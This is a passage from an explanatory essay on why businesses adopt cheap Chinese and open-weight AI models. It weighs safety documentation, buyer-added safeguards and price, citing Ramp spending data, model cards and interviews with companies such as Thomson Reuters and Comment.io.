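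These buyers may ignore safety language. Consistent with this, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its model card said about risk. But buyers who ignore a model card can still worry about safety. In IT Brew, one buyer wonders whether her company wants to offer customers a Chinese model. Another, Nowlan of the software company SmartBear, worries that models may carry political biases from China, but doesn't expect this to matter much for the technical tasks his company is testing. Both considered where the model came from and what it would do, but neither mentioned what its developer had promised. None of the leading Chinese models comes with thorough test results, so a buyer choosing between them has little safety language to base the choice on.

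Buyers may instead add their own safeguards, as Cooley and others advise, and companies with good engineers can certainly do so. Thomson Reuters, for example, adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a model called Snowdon, then used it to build Thomson-1, which reviews documents that Claude previously handled. Lawyers using a document review tool are unlikely to ask it much about explosives, so the task removes some of the risk. But Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer cited cost and capability as the reasons for the choice, and extra training for legal work isn't a safeguard in itself.

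Some American companies have taken the opposite approach. DeepSeek was the fastest-growing software vendor relative to its size in Ramp's data for June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026*. These customers were paying DeepSeek directly and sending data through its platform, which gave up the main security advantage of open weights. They may still have checked DeepSeek's answers. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies add a filter, run their own tests or do neither.

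The evidence for price is stronger. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report in which open models had 20% of usage by tokens but only 4% of revenue. On those figures, a token from a closed model earns about six times as much as one from an open model. Part of the gap probably comes from companies giving the easier work to open models. Anthropic's Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from the company, and Kharazian says in Nolan's piece that he thinks this is because many businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

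An important condition for adoption is that the cheaper model is good enough. The head of Comment.io, a start-up making a writing tool for programmers, told Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that saving a few dollars isn't worth two or three weeks of fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. He expects to look at Chinese and open models once the American companies stop subsidising their subscriptions. Platform users' heavy spending also suggests that they aren't just trying to cut their bills. Ramp interprets this to mean that cheap models let them do more with AI.

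Low prices for adequate quality therefore explain more of the adoption than the other two possibilities, although all three could apply to the same company. Price doesn't explain why roughly 94% of the AI-spending businesses in Ramp's data had not paid for a platform offering these cheaper models. Ramp thinks OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from better distribution, better products and greater trust. Some of the businesses that hadn't paid may be avoiding Chinese models because of security worries like the ones the House committee chairs raised. Better safety documents might persuade a few of them, but nobody appears to have asked them whether they would.
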